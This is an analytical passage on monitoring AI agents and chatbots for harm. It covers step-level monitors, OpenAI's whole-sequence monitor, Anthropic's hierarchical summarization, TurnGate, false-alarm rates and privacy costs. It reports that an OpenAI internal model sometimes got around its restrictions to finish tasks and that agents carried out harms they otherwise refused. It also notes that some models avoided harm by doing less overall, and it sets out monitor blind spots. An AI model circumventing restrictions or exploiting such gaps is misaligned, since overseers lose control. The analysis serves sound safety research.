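Agents that operate computers can do harm through a series of clicks and commands that all look routine. *SEAM* (2026) tests this with tasks in which the instruction and each screen are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. Across 11 models, agents often carried out harms that they refused when the harm was stated openly. The paper attributes this to agents recognizing the harm but failing to act on that recognition, so a separate monitor might catch some of these cases. The proprietary models that avoided the harm did so largely by doing less in general, which is another form of false alarm.

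Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, measured how well such monitors work. Nine agents attempted 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, and 52 harmful requests of the kind people send to chatbots. Four language models served as monitors. They judged the agent's work step by step, and a flag at any step counted as a flag for the whole task. On average, the results were:

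| Harmful task | What the monitor saw | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-style request | Instruction, agent's reasoning and actions | 94% |
| Computer task | Instruction, agent's reasoning and actions | 77% |
| Computer task | Actions only | 65% |

The monitors missed nearly a quarter of the harmful computer tasks even though they could read the instruction, which was often openly malicious. A single command reveals little about its purpose. For example, copying a folder of pictures could be part of a backup or a theft.

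The last two rows aren't strictly comparable. For the actions-only test, Tian and colleagues left out tasks that the agent had refused at once, since there were no actions to judge. The middle row includes those tasks, and a refusal is a strong hint that the task was harmful, so the 77% may be too high for tasks that an agent carries out.

A bigger gap in the study is that the monitors saw only harmful tasks. The 77% that the paper calls "accuracy" is therefore only the share of harmful tasks they caught. GPT-4o flagged 81% of the computer tasks and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 76%. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether GPT-4o was better at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones or just more likely to flag any task.

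OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and sometimes got around its restrictions to finish a task. Controls that approved or blocked single actions were not enough, because each action could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

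When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. The company gives no percentages. It says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing needless interruptions. Loss of accuracy on long transcripts is also a problem for this kind of monitor.

### Many sessions by one user

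Even a monitor that reads complete sessions perfectly would miss a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by producing fake clicks. If someone asks an AI agent to click a button on a website, they may be testing the site. If they ask thousands of times, they may be running a fraud. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, use this example to explain a method that Anthropic introduced when it first let Claude operate computers:

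1. A language model summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened.
2. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It classifies the possible harm and cites typical interactions.
3. People read the reports that look worrying and check the cited interactions.

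An ordinary classifier would pass on only a score for each interaction, so a thousand clicks that are harmful only in combination would look harmless. The summaries also describe what the user was doing, which lets the second step compare interactions. They can even reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically mention them.

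Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared a sample of first-level summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. But they judged completeness one interaction at a time, and which details matter can depend on the other interactions. A click farm could still be detected if a few summaries were poor, because it shows up in nearly all of them. A harm that depends on one detail from March and another from June can be detected only if the summaries keep both, and when the model wrote the March summary, nothing available to it showed that the detail would matter.

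The reports on overall patterns are harder to check. Reviewers first read the report, and if they agreed that it pointed to a violation, they looked at the cited interactions and a random sample of others. They found the reports highly reliable. This procedure is good at exposing false alarms, but it provides little evidence about users whose reports looked innocent, and the reviewers knew what they were supposed to find. Sumers and colleagues also compared the harm classifications with the reviewers' judgments but give no figures.

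Tian and colleagues tried hierarchical summarization on single computer tasks, where it improved detection by up to 13%. Most of those tasks took only eight to ten steps, so the gain can't have come from shortening a long history. Perhaps asking for a summary first makes a monitor assess the steps together. As before, the test included no harmless tasks.

### What larger units cost

An exchange classifier can interrupt a reply after a few words, but TurnGate needs the complete answer before it decides, so the user waits for the chatbot to finish writing. Shen and colleagues call the added delay negligible, but they count only the time the monitor itself takes. In Guo and colleagues' tests, an average turn took 9.6 seconds without a monitor, 12.9 with TrajSafe and 18.3 with gpt-oss-safeguard. A report on a user's overall pattern comes later still, after at least some of the interactions are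 over, so it can help Anthropic ban a fraudster but can't undo clicks already made.

False alarms are the most serious obstacle for monitors of conversations. TurnGate stopped 16.6% of harmless dialogues, while Anthropic's exchange classifiers refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The harmless dialogues in Shen and colleagues' test were designed to resemble attacks, so TurnGate's rate in normal use should be far lower. If it were 1%, and one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a monitor that caught 82% of the harmful ones would still raise about 12 false alarms in every 13.

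A mistake also does more harm when the unit of action is larger. Wrongly stopping a reply is a nuisance, but wrongly closing an account can lose the user years of work, and according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a ban may extend to the same user's other accounts. The company relies on human review and appeals to catch errors. This is sensible, but it means that strangers read private conversations, and they have more to read when the unit is larger.

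Summaries reduce the amount of reading. Anthropic applies the same access rules to them as to the original conversations, and its reviewers mostly open the interactions a report cites. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. Both companies still have a machine search ordinary people's conversations for signs of danger. Someone in distress may want a chatbot to remember what they said last week, or may have opened a new chat so that it wouldn't.

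Labels become scarce as units get longer. A rater can label a message in seconds, but would need about 25 hours to read an agent's session of 500,000 tokens (roughly 375,000 words, at 250 words a minute). Generated data can fill part of the gap, but Shen and colleagues' 8,000 harmful dialogues come from only 400 aims in two fields. When they trained TurnGate on chemistry alone, it missed 50% of the harmful dialogues about cybersecurity, compared with 21% when they trained it on cybersecurity.

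The labels that do exist often reflect hindsight. For *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), annotators who had been told the attacker's aim labeled 2,177 dialogues turn by turn. The calculation of t* also takes the aim g as given. Someone who knows the aim can see intent in an innocent first question, and a judge trained on such labels may learn to do the same even when it isn't given the aim.
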